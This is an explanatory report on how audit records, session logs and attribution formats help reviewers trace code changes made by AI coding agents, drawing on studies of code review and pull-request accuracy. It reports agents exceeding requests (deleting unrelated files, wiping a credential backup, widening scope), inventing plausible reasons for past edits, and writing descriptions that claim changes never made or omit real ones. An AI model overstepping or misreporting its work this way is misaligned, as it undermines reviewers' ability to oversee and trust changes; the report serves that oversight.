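# Audit logs of code changes made by AI agents: what they tell a reviewer about what changed and why

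## What a reviewer of an agent's code change has to judge

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands over many steps to carry out a request. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot are familiar examples. Software teams use such agents to write changes to production software, the software their customers depend on. Someone on the team then has to approve each change or, if it later causes a failure, explain it. What that person has to go on is the change log: any stored record that accompanies the agent's change, from a one-line label ("AI-generated") to a transcript of the whole run. (Developers also use "change log" for a list of release notes, which is a different thing.)

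### From request to merge

In this invented example, a company's billing service emails invoices, and some customers have been getting the same invoice twice. A developer asks a coding agent to stop the duplicate emails, which begins a session. A session is one continuous run of work between a person and an agent, and it may cover several tasks. The agent searches the repository, reads the mailing code and adds a check for whether an invoice has already gone out before sending it. It also raises the database timeout, which is how long the program waits for the database before giving up, from 5 seconds to 30.

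The diff is the list of lines added and removed. The agent saves its edits as a commit, a snapshot in the repository's history with an author's name and a short message. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a written description, submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

The trajectory is the full ordered record of the run that produced the diff. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩. Here u₀ is the request, and m_final is the agent's closing summary. Each round in between contains the agent's messages m, its tool calls c (searches, file reads, edits, test commands) and their results o. If the agent first tried another fix and reverted it after a test failed, only the trajectory records this.

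Many agent-written changes reach the shared code without a human comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84.0% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had either no recorded review or reviews by other agents only. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace, so the share without human oversight is probably lower, by an unknown amount. Still, for many changes, the first person to study the record closely may be someone investigating a failure.

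### What changed

The reviewer needs to know everything that changed and why. The invoice diff contains both edits, so anyone who reads it to the end will see the new timeout, but they may not know what it does. If other parts of the billing service share that database connection, a stuck query can now hold it six times as long as before, and the diff doesn't identify those parts.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how much of an agent's patch is unneeded. They took 6,728 successful agent patches to real Python projects, reverted each block of changed lines separately and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded by this measure, and 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed changed how the program behaved. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded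 blocks came from debugging steps, while 83% came from the steps in which the agent wrote the fix itself. A reviewer is therefore more likely to find an unneeded edit that looks like a sensible part of the fix, such as a timeout, than one that looks like a forgotten print statement.

Human developers also write code that their tasks don't need. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, against 86.4% in developers' own patches for the same tasks. Under a stricter check, the agents' small advantage became a 4.5-point deficit, though that check favours developers by construction because it uses their patches as a guide to the intended behaviour. Goel and colleagues treat their count of unneeded blocks as an upper bound, because code that no test requires may still serve the developer's intent.

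A diff covers only files in the repository, but an agent with a command line can also make changes elsewhere. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts installs, database migrations, deployments, and changes to permissions or infrastructure as changes of state, along with edits and commits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents on harmless tasks deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials and rewriting configuration that the user had never mentioned. They logged the agents' tool calls through two separate channels to catch such actions. A reviewer who has only the diff has no such record. If the invoice agent had also tested its new code against the live mail server, customers would have received the emails, but the diff would be the same.

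### Three senses of "why"

Why did the timeout go up? The word covers three different things, and they need different records.

The request is what the person asked for, including any constraints. Here it accounts for the duplicate check but not the timeout. A reviewer needs the request in the person's own words, and the opening message may not be enough because people add conditions during a session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that lost track of earlier instructions and, for instance, deleted something the developer had asked them to keep. A reviewer who sees only the last instruction could not notice such a mistake. The same analysis found that 66.99% of the episodes in which agents exceeded a request involved widening its scope, sometimes because the agent took a question about the code as permission to rewrite it.

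The rationale is the stated reason for choosing this implementation over others. It may appear in a message during the run, the commit message, the pull request description or a separate note about the decision. The timeout may have no stated reason anywhere.

The cause of an edit is whatever led the model to produce it, whether or not anyone stated it. The timeout change has three possible explanations. The first is that the mailing job sends an invoice, reaches the five-second limit before it can mark the invoice as sent, and tries again. In that case the short timeout causes the duplicates, and raising it is arguably the better part of the fix. The second is that the agent's test database was slow and the agent raised the limit to make a test pass, which production does not need. The third is that nothing in the run prompted the edit, and the model wrote 30 because similar code in its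 training data often has 30. All three fit the same diff and the same request, but a careful reviewer would treat them differently.

An agent's explanation of a change can't establish what caused it, because the explanation is another output of the same model. How closely a stated rationale matches the actual cause is called its faithfulness, and measuring it takes experiments. The order of events in a trajectory does narrow the possible causes, though. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a real case similar to the invoice example, from a system in which one model raises concerns about a planned change, another criticises those concerns and a main agent writes the code. The task was to add one argument, `header_rows`, to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. The agent added it but also removed an existing class variable and added a new `read()` method, and the patch failed the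 hidden tests. Nothing in the request suggested a `read()` method. The trace shows that, during planning, the reviewing model raised the question of what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. No reply ruled the question out of scope, and the main agent built the method. A run without the debate produced a 24-line patch that stayed within the request and passed. One run with the debate and one without can't prove that the debate caused the extra method, but together with the trace they give a reviewer much more evidence than the diff does.

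### What reviewers of human code needed to know

Reviewers had trouble understanding why code was changed before coding agents existed. For their 2013 paper *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. More programmers ranked finding defects as their top reason for doing reviews than any other reason (44%), but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Comments that asked about or explained the change were more frequent, and programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review. One senior developer said the hardest part of review was "understanding the reason of the change".

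Written descriptions helped reviewers only some of the time. Reviewers considered a description good if it covered what had changed and why, but some complained that authors described one change when they had made several. When the description wasn't enough, reviewers tried running the code or sent an email, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked to the author in person.

*Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) sorts 900 discussion threads that began with a reviewer's question into seven needs. The threads came from the open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt. Reviewers most often needed to know whether an alternative solution would work. The second most frequent need was to check that they had understood the change correctly, and the third was rationale, meaning why the project needed the change or why the author had built it this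 way. Less often, reviewers wanted context for the code, asked whether some part was necessary, called for an expert, or asked whether the change should be split. Splitting was the rarest need, though developers interviewed for the study rated it as very important.

One of their threads resembles the timeout case. In three messages, a reviewer remarks that an edit looks unrelated and asks whether it belongs in a separate commit, the author replies that the new input is needed to log the delete options, and the reviewer accepts this. For almost every kind of need, the median time to a first reply was under seven hours, although about 18% of the threads never got an answer. The count covers only needs that reviewers typed as questions. In a focus group at a software company, one participant said that he walked over to the colleague who had written the code, which leaves no thread to study.

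### When the author is an agent

This kind of review depends heavily on being able to ask the author about the change. A human author who raised a timeout can usually say whether a query was slow or a test kept failing. People misremember and make their reasons sound neater than they were, but they have some memory of the work, and a colleague can question them further about it.

A language model answers from its training and the text in its context. Suppose a reviewer returns to the invoice change a month later and asks the agent why it changed the timeout. Unless a tool loads the saved trajectory, the agent has the code, the diff and the question, but no record of the original run. It can still give a plausible reason, such as slow queries causing retries, because that would generally be a good reason for such an edit. The reviewer has no way to tell this answer from a recollection. The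 reviewer can instead ask the developer who typed the request, but the developer may never have noticed the timeout.

Reviewers seem to check AI-written code differently from human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, using matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. To verify difficult logic, 70.9% said they would ask a human author for clarification, while 50.0% said they would ask the person who had prompted the agent about AI-written code. One respondent wrote that with generated code there is "no author intent to appeal to". The share who approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases rose from 28.5% for human code to 55.2% for AI code, while the share who rely mainly on tests fell from 41.0% to 23.8%. These answers are self-reported, and people do not always review the way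 they say they do.

Records of actual reviews support this, though less clearly. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) classified the opening comments of review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Among comments written by humans, 31% of those on human-written code sought understanding, compared with 17% of those on agent-written code. Reviewers may have given up asking, or the agents' changes may have been simpler. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether agents' answers about their own reasons were true. In one of their examples, a reviewer asked an agent to move some unrelated edits into a separate pull request, and the agent replied that it would create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent answered that it could not create pull requests. The thread ran to 16 turns. If an agent's account of what it can do is this unreliable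 while the work is still open, its later account of why it did something deserves at least as much suspicion.

### What would count as enough

A change log gives a reviewer enough information if they can use it to approve the change, reject it or ask a specific question, and they make the right choice more often than with the diff alone.

Reviewers need to ask specific questions because unresolved doubt can hold up a change. Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably fine but they cannot verify it in time. For human-written code, the most common answer was to request targeted evidence (44.7%). For AI-written code, it was to block the change until someone resolved the doubt (43.9%, against 19.4% for human-written code). A useful record would let reviewers request targeted evidence for some of the changes they now block. For example, "Which query ran past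 five seconds, and does it do so in production?" is a better question to ask an agent than "Why this timeout?" because a person can check the answer without taking the agent's word for it.

A record can help a reviewer decide what to test even when what the agent wrote in it is false. Luo and colleagues describe a task on cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. During its run, the agent noted that its new conversion path would still apply users' custom conversion functions. The reviewer, also an AI system, tested this claim by registering a custom function that always returned 999 and running the new path. The result was 1, which showed that the claim was wrong.

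The harder condition is that the record makes the reviewer right more often. This is easy to forget because a reviewer who has read a long explanation tends to feel better informed, whether or not the explanation is true. The record has to be compared with the diff alone, since the diff is always there and reading anything more takes time. In Luo and colleagues' trials, which used AI reviewers and not people, access to the full trajectory raised the share of known problems found only from 23.03% to 25.87%. For the invoice change, a test result showing a query cut off at five seconds, followed directly by the edit, would probably meet the condition. A sentence in the pull request description calling 30 seconds "more robust" would not, because the reviewer still couldn't tell whether the change was a repair or a workaround for a slow test database.

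## What change logs record about an agent's edits

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US government's standards institute, gives a standard list of what an audit log should contain. Its control AU-3 requires each record to establish six things: what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and which people or things it involved. For the timeout edit in the invoice example, the six entries might be "file modified", "5 October, 09:42", "billing repository", "coding agent", "success" and the name of the developer's account.

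None of the six is a reason, though the catalogue requires reasons elsewhere. For example, an organisation that lets people run privileged commands over a remote connection must document its rationale in the system's security plan, not in the log. NIST also lets organisations add their own fields to audit records, so a company could require a reason for every edit and still comply. However, the guidance on AU-3 warns that extra information can mislead a reader or make the important entries harder to find. NIST last updated the catalogue in August 2025 and did not list AU-3 among the new or revised controls.

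When a record doesn't give the reason for a change, an investigator can ask a human author but can't rely on an agent to recall it. Several companies and standards groups have designed records for code written by agents. These records differ mainly in how precisely they link a line of code to the conversation that produced it, and in how much of that conversation they keep.

### An Agent Trace record, field by field

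In January 2026, Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, proposed an open format for labelling AI-written code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines what a record contains and leaves the storage location up to each tool. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules team and Git AI among the format's supporters in its own post, *Agent Trace* (2026).

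A record of the timeout edit could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value for the timeout edit | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | 0.1 | Yes |
| `id` | A unique identifier for this record | Yes |
| `timestamp` | 5 October 2026, 09:42 UTC | Yes |
| `vcs` | Git, with the identifier of the commit | No |
| `tool` | The agent's name and version | No |
| `path` | `billing/database.py` | Yes |
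| `url` | A link to the saved conversation | No |
| `contributor` | `ai`, with the model's identifier | No |
| `start_line`, `end_line` | 18, 18 | Yes |
| `content_hash` | A short fingerprint of the text on line 18 | No |
| `related` | Further links, such as one to the prompt | No |
| `metadata` | Anything the vendor wants to add | No |

A record lists files, each file lists the conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation lists line ranges, so one record can cover the whole invoice change. The entry for the duplicate check would differ from the entry for the timeout only in its path, line numbers and fingerprint. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the record alone which of the two edits the developer asked for.

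The contributor field can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. `mixed` covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, so a reviewer can't tell from it which of them made the final edit. No field records the person's name. An investigator who needs the identity that AU-3 requires has to get it from the commit or the linked conversation.

Deleted code is harder to represent. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but a range consists of line numbers in the new version of the file, where deleted lines don't appear. For the Astropy patch described earlier, an Agent Trace record could give the position of the new `read()` method but not of the class variable the agent removed. A reviewer would see that removal only in the diff.

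The smallest record that Cursor considers valid, printed in the specification's appendix, has a version, an identifier, a time, one file path, the contributor type `ai` and a range from line 1 to line 50. A reader can tell that an AI wrote the first 50 lines of one file and when the tool recorded it, but not which model wrote them, in which commit or in response to what. Even the word `ai` is optional under the formal schema. A small mistake in the schema also means that a strict checker would reject Cursor's own examples, because they use the version number 0.1.0 and the schema accepts only two-part numbers such as 0.1.

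No core field in Agent Trace holds the reason for a change. Cursor's list of what the format doesn't cover names legal ownership, training data and code quality, but not reasons. A vendor could put a reason in `metadata`, but other vendors' tools wouldn't be built to read it there. Teams that want reasons in a fixed place can write separate decision records. Cognition explains the omission by saying that agent conversations are too long to store practically in the record. Keeping them elsewhere also keeps personal information out of the attribution data. A reviewer can follow a record back to the conversation only if the tool filled in the optional link and the conversation still exists, although Cognition says that a repository with Agent Trace records will always be able to link back to the context that created its code.

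### From a line back to its record

Suppose the billing service fails in the spring and an investigator wants to know where the 30-second timeout came from. Cursor sets out a lookup in three steps:

1. Run the version control system's "blame" command, which finds the commit that last changed a given line.
2. Find the Agent Trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range in the record that contains the line.

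The lookup in the third step needs the line's original number, because line numbers in a record describe the file as it was at the recorded commit. If someone has since added six lines above the timeout, it is now on line 24, but the record still lists it on line 18. Git's blame command can report the original number as well as the current one. The lookup also needs a link between the record and a commit. The minimal record has none, so the tool that stores it would have to supply one, for example by attaching the record to the commit.

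Rewriting the history also breaks the link. Developers often rebase their work, which means replaying a series of commits on top of newer code. Git gives each replayed commit a new identifier, so looking up the new one doesn't find a record filed under the old one. Cursor's format avoids this problem for Jujutsu, a newer version control system, by storing Jujutsu's change IDs, which stay the same through a rebase. For Git, Cursor lets the developers of each tool decide how to handle rebases and merges, and expects them to try different solutions.

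Those solutions have had bugs. In May 2026, Git AI, an open-source tool that tracks AI-written lines, fixed a bug that dropped the metadata about human authorship when a developer combined several commits into one during a rebase (Git AI, 2026). The same changelog lists a new test for attribution after several people reformat the same code. Reformatting is a problem for any lookup that starts with blame. If a formatter changes the spacing on line 18, blame finds the formatting commit instead of the agent's. A merge can cause the same problem, because a person who resolves a conflict by hand may create lines that blame assigns to the merge commit.

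The content hash is a fingerprint computed from the text in a range. It is meant to help a tool recognise the same text after it moves within a file or to another file. It works poorly when code is reformatted, since changing one character normally produces a different fingerprint. A single short line is also hard to identify this way. For example, if three files contain the same timeout setting, all three lines have the same fingerprint.

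Some edits never pass through the agent's editing tool. An agent renaming a function in 200 files may write a small script and run it. A logger that records only edits made through the editing tool would then record the script but not the 200 changes. Cursor says tools should still attribute this code to the agent, and suggests saving a copy of the files before and after the script runs and comparing them. That would catch the changes, but if a person or a second agent edited the same files between the two copies, the comparison would attribute their changes to the first agent too.

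Even when a lookup succeeds, the link it returns may not open. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Blame missing Agent Conversation summary*, jduffin_adobe reported that the editor's attribution view was missing the summary of the conversation behind the code. The reply was that Cursor had intended the feature for its newer privacy mode, not the legacy one. In another thread, *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a customer asks how long Cursor keeps the sessions of agents that run on its servers. The customer had found neither a stated period nor a way to delete the sessions, and reasonably wanted a short period to protect the privacy of its own customers. But once a session is deleted, an investigator can no longer open the link to it.

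The specification has not visibly changed since January. The published text is still version 0.1.0 with the status "RFC" (request for comments), and the question about rebases and merges is still open. In *Agent Trace* (2026), published in April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks placed the specification in the "Assess" category of its technology guide and reported early interest from teams.

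### Links to a message or to a whole session

Git AI connects code to the conversation more precisely. Cunniffe describes the tool's development in *Shipping Message-level Attribution*. The first version, in July 2025, recorded only which agent and model had written each line. The developers then began to save whole transcripts and link lines to them, but this was too coarse. If one session produced 10,000 lines across dozens of files, every line pointed to the same transcript. Since version 1.4.0, the record for each line identifies both the session and a message within it. Git AI stores these records in Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing the commit itself.

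For the invoice change, the investigator could go from line 18 to the point in the conversation where the agent raised the timeout, and see the developer's message, the model's reasoning and the tool calls that led to the edit. This saves a lot of reading, since Cunniffe says sessions today can reach tens of megabytes. He also reports that it is easy to save sessions but very hard to retrieve useful intent from them. Cunniffe is writing about his own product and gives no figures for how often the link leads to the right message.

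A link to the exact message that made a change can also cause a reader to miss the explanation, which may come earlier in the session. In the Astropy case, a reader who followed a link to the message that produced the `read()` method would probably have missed the planning discussion that raised the idea. The invoice agent might see a query time out early in the session and change the setting forty messages later. The investigator should start at the linked message and read backward.

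According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit by its cloud-based Copilot agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included an `Agent-Logs-Url` line that links to the session log. The link normally survives a rebase, which copies commit messages along with the changes, but it can disappear when someone combines several commits and writes a new message.

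The log behind the link shows the agent's "internal reasoning" and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and check its work, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. A developer can also add to the request while the agent is working. The logs now include setup steps as well, with the output of a team's own setup commands, according to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026). In the invoice case, that output might show that the agent was working with a slow test database, which would be useful evidence about the timeout.

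But the link covers the whole commit. If the agent committed the two invoice edits together, the investigator gets one log for both and has to search it for the timeout.

Where the agent ran also affects whether anyone can read the log later. Anyone with repository access can see sessions of GitHub's cloud agent, which users can archive but not delete. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private unless the developer shares or deletes them. These local sessions contain much the same material. For the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub lists prompts, responses, the tools used and details of the modified files.

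GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that enterprise customers can collect prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients centrally by streaming them to their own log storage as they occur. Customers can also request the data afterwards, but only for the last 48 hours. An investigator who starts work a month after a change therefore needs the company to have already turned on streaming, unless the session itself is still available.

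### Records built around the run

GitLab designed its record for accountability. Its AI Governance Dashboard, now in beta, shows which agents ran, who used them and which projects they touched. For a session with GitLab's own agent, GitLab records the developer's prompt, the tools the agent called, the model and the project it changed. It also records the agent's connections through MCP, a protocol that gives agents access to outside tools and data. An auditor can download a copy of the session that GitLab describes as immutable.

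The dashboard also covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex running on developers' own machines, once someone installs the necessary software. A background job sends Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes. A machine without the software would presumably send nothing, so an agent may have run even if the dashboard shows no session.

GitLab says the record shows who ran the agent, what it did and who is accountable, which is close to the AU-3 list. The prompt is a useful addition because it gives the reviewer the request in the developer's own words. But GitLab's announcement doesn't mention linking a session to particular lines or recording the agent's stated reasons.

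OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data engineers use to monitor running software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of agent operations, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for individual calls to a model. If the invoice agent followed these conventions, the timeout edit would appear as a call to an editing tool. The call's arguments, if the team records them, would probably include the file path and the new value. The surrounding spans would cover the agent's searches and test runs, including those that led to no change in the code.

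*The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, from the newsletter TinyFish, criticises the conventions from an auditor's point of view. The agent fields hold an identifier, a name and a version, which let a developer trace a failure to a particular build, but they don't record who authorised the agent or under what constraints. This matters for the first sense of "why", the request. If the developer had told the agent to leave the database settings alone, the timeout edit would breach that instruction, but these fields would look the same as for a permitted edit.

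The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the AI and MCP conventions both still had the status "Development" in May 2026. Release 1.37 replaced the field that names the model's provider, and release 1.41 changed the rules for naming tool calls. A search written for last year's logs may therefore miss entries in this year's logs.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes the most complete of these designs. The format is still a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its records have two parts, a session trace and a file attribution. The session trace preserves the whole conversation as a series of messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, and system events. The file attribution lists the files and line ranges that the conversation produced, and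 closely resembles an Agent Trace record. Birkholz and Heldt want both because neither can fully replace the other.

The format is based on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents, and the notes on those sessions show that the raw logs vary widely in what they record. Only three of the five agents use an identifier to connect a tool call to its result. Without one, an investigator has to work out from the order of entries which test result the agent had seen before it changed the timeout. Cursor's session logs had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so they could not meet even AU-3's requirement to establish when an event occurred. Codex sometimes stores the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so a reviewer can see that a reasoning entry exists but can't read it.

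Much of the file attribution could come from the session trace. Birkholz and Heldt describe a program that would go through the entries in order, pick out calls to known editing tools, take the file path from each call and check that the edit succeeded. By February 2026, they had not built it or tested this part of the format on real data. As described, the program would miss files that an agent changed by running a script, because it looks only for the names of editing tools. The draft has had at least one later version, and slides for an IETF meeting still present the two parts as views of one record.

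### Which record answers which question

The table applies each design to the timeout edit, assuming that logging is on and any links still work. "If stated" means the agent's reason is available only if the agent wrote one during the run.

| Record | Which lines? | Who or what made the edit? | What did the developer ask for? | What reason did the agent give? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU-3 audit record | No, at most the file | Agent and account | No | No |
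| Agent Trace, record only | Yes | AI or human, and the model if filled in | No | No |
| Agent Trace with its link | Yes | As above, plus what the conversation shows | Yes | If stated |
| Git AI | Yes | Agent and model | Yes, from the linked message or earlier ones | If stated |
| GitHub's cloud agent | By commit | Copilot and the person who gave the task | Yes | If stated |
| GitLab's session record | By project | Agent, model and developer | Yes | Not among the listed contents |
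| OpenTelemetry | Only through the arguments of a tool call | Agent's name and version | If the team records messages | If stated and recorded |
| Verifiable Agent Conversations | Planned, not yet tested | Agent and model, where the log has them | Yes | If stated and not encrypted |

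## How well pull request descriptions match the code

Most reviewers read the pull request description first, and the agent that wrote the code usually wrote the description too. For the invoice change, the description might read, "Stops duplicate invoice emails by checking whether an invoice has already gone out. Adds tests." This could mislead a reviewer because the agent may not have added any tests, and the description leaves out the new timeout.

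*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and from repositories with more than 100 stars. There were too many to read, so the researchers computed a score for each and annotated 974 by hand.

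### What the score can detect

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a better match:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent.

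Here are three invented descriptions, with each part scored as either 0 or 1 for simplicity:

| Description | Scope | File type | Task type | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims new tests, but no test file changed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Names the right files, but gives a false reason for the timeout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| Gives one vague line for a very large change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | No |

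The first description falls just below the threshold. The second might give the five-second limit as the cause of the duplicate emails, when the agent had raised the limit to get past a slow test database. It still gets a perfect score because no part of the formula checks the stated reason against anything. The third has a bad mismatch in scope, but that isn't enough by itself to flag a pull request. Leaving out the timeout might not lower the score, since a short description suits a small change. The score therefore checks some of what a description says about what changed, but hardly any of what it says about why.

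### Why 1.7% is not the true rate

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for Copilot. The Claude Code rate is based on only two flagged pull requests out of 220.

To check the score, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. About three in four of the pull requests the score flagged were clearly misaligned (precision 0.742), and it flagged just over half of all the clearly misaligned ones (recall 0.548). The published ratios imply that the sample contained 42 clearly misaligned pull requests, and that the score flagged 23 of them, missed 19 and wrongly flagged 8 others.

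The 406 flagged pull requests can be corrected for the score's errors in two ways, but neither gives a reliable estimate because the sample doesn't resemble the full set. Gong and colleagues stratified the sample by agent, task type and score, and the score flagged about 5% of it, three times the overall rate. Multiplying 406 by the precision and dividing by the recall gives about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%, but is valid only if the sample resembles the full set. The other method applies the share of clear mismatches among the sample's unflagged pull requests (19 of 569) to all 22,841 unflagged ones, then adds the correctly flagged cases. It gives about 4.6%, but the unflagged part of the sample was not random.

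The true rate is probably above 1.7%, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how far above. Neither estimate includes partially aligned descriptions, which the 1.7% figure treats as aligned. The researchers also used their labels to choose the 0.61 threshold, so the score may do worse on new pull requests.

### Claimed but absent changes, and understated scope

The 974 annotated pull requests were the 600 in the sample and 374 others that the score had flagged. Of the 974 pull requests, 432 were partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4% of the 432, the description included changes that the agent had not made, which Gong and colleagues call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text. In the invoice example, the nonexistent tests would be a phantom change and the missing timeout would be understated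 scope.

These shares mostly reflect the kinds of mismatch that the score detects well. They are also heavily influenced by Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and whose mismatches were 74.0% phantom changes. Cursor's most common problem was understated scope (52.8%).

A reviewer has to look for each of the description's claims in the diff to find phantom changes, and for each of the diff's edits in the description to find unmentioned ones. The diff won't show why a claimed change is missing. For example, the agent may have requested an edit that its tool never applied, which only the trajectory would record.

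Phantom changes are harder to spot when the agent did edit the right file. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes a Codex pull request to the audio library wavesurfer.js that was supposed to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that the program wouldn't recompute it on every zoom. The new code checks a field for the stored data but never fills it, so for decoded audio the program still recomputes the data each time. The repository's owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening it, without a comment. A check of file types would probably have found nothing wrong. In another case, from a project called softmaple, the description said the agent had split the program's output into chunks, but the diff contained no such change and the built program was byte-for-byte identical to the old one.

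Language models can look for mismatches like these by comparing the text with the code. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tested six open models on real commits altered so that the message no longer matched the code. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced false alarms but made them miss more mismatches. Including the surrounding code helped larger models but sometimes made smaller ones perform worse.

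### Whether bad descriptions lead to rejection

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The flagged ones they merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the other merged pull requests. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust, though they acknowledge that observational data can't establish the cause.

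Much of the gap in acceptance comes from Copilot. Maintainers merged only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests (3.4%), compared with 59.4% of its other pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rate calculated from the published figures is about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20.

Copilot's result may reflect unfinished work more than distrust. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) examined Copilot pull requests that included tests. In 99% of them, the commits that existed when Copilot opened the pull request changed no files. Copilot opens the pull request first and adds the code afterwards. If the run then fails or the developer abandons it, the description may promise work that the diff doesn't contain. The mismatch would show up in the score, and the maintainer would close the pull request because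 there was nothing to merge.

Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the 234 were drafts or had empty diffs. They advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that the 234 include some such cases. The link between mismatches and rejection remained after they controlled for the amount of code changed, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. Those controls might account for some of the empty diffs, but none identifies an abandoned run.

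Most of the other flagged pull requests came from Codex, whose acceptance rate was 62.5% for flagged pull requests and 87.2% for the rest. A misleading description can't have reduced a reviewer's trust in a change that no reviewer read, and Codex pull requests often had no separate reviewer. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that the median Codex pull request was closed or merged after 0.02 hours, or about a minute, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. In the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the person running Codex usually both opened and merged the pull request. Across all agents, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review of any kind for 61% of pull requests in popular repositories.

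Qi and colleagues examined which factors were associated with acceptance in 1,105 closed performance fixes. Rejected fixes had longer descriptions overall, with a median of 271 words against 97 for merged ones. But this difference disappeared among fixes by the same agent, whether Copilot, Codex or Devin, because agents differ in both style and acceptance rate. A repository's past merge rate for agent pull requests predicted acceptance much better. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

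One of the paper's tests does suggest that a description's accuracy matters to whether a fix is merged. A language model reviewed 40 pairs of fixes without knowing their outcomes. Each pair came from the same agent and repository, and had one merged fix and one rejected fix. The model judged that the description overclaimed in 14 of the rejected fixes and 7 of the merged ones. The sample is small and the judge was a model, but the pairing rules out differences between agents or repositories as the explanation.

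The merge-time figures are even weaker evidence, and they cover only the 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers merged. The breakdown by agent includes 112 of these and gives an average of about 34 hours, so three very slow merges seem to account for much of the 55.8-hour average. Flagged pull requests received fewer comments on average than the others (0.37 against 0.64), so the comment counts don't suggest that reviewers spent the extra time working out what the descriptions meant.

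### Why other studies found a close match

Two other studies published in January 2026 had more favourable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The study used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and ordinary text, to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers called an embedding, then measured how similar the two embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. The median was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. A simpler measure, based on shared words, gave medians of only 0.09 and 0.07, because descriptions and code use different vocabulary.

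These results are compatible with the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. A median describes the typical pull request, and even a mismatch rate of 5% would barely change it. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded unmerged pull requests, which made up almost three quarters of the flagged cases. They also removed agent pull requests without patch text, which would exclude empty diffs.

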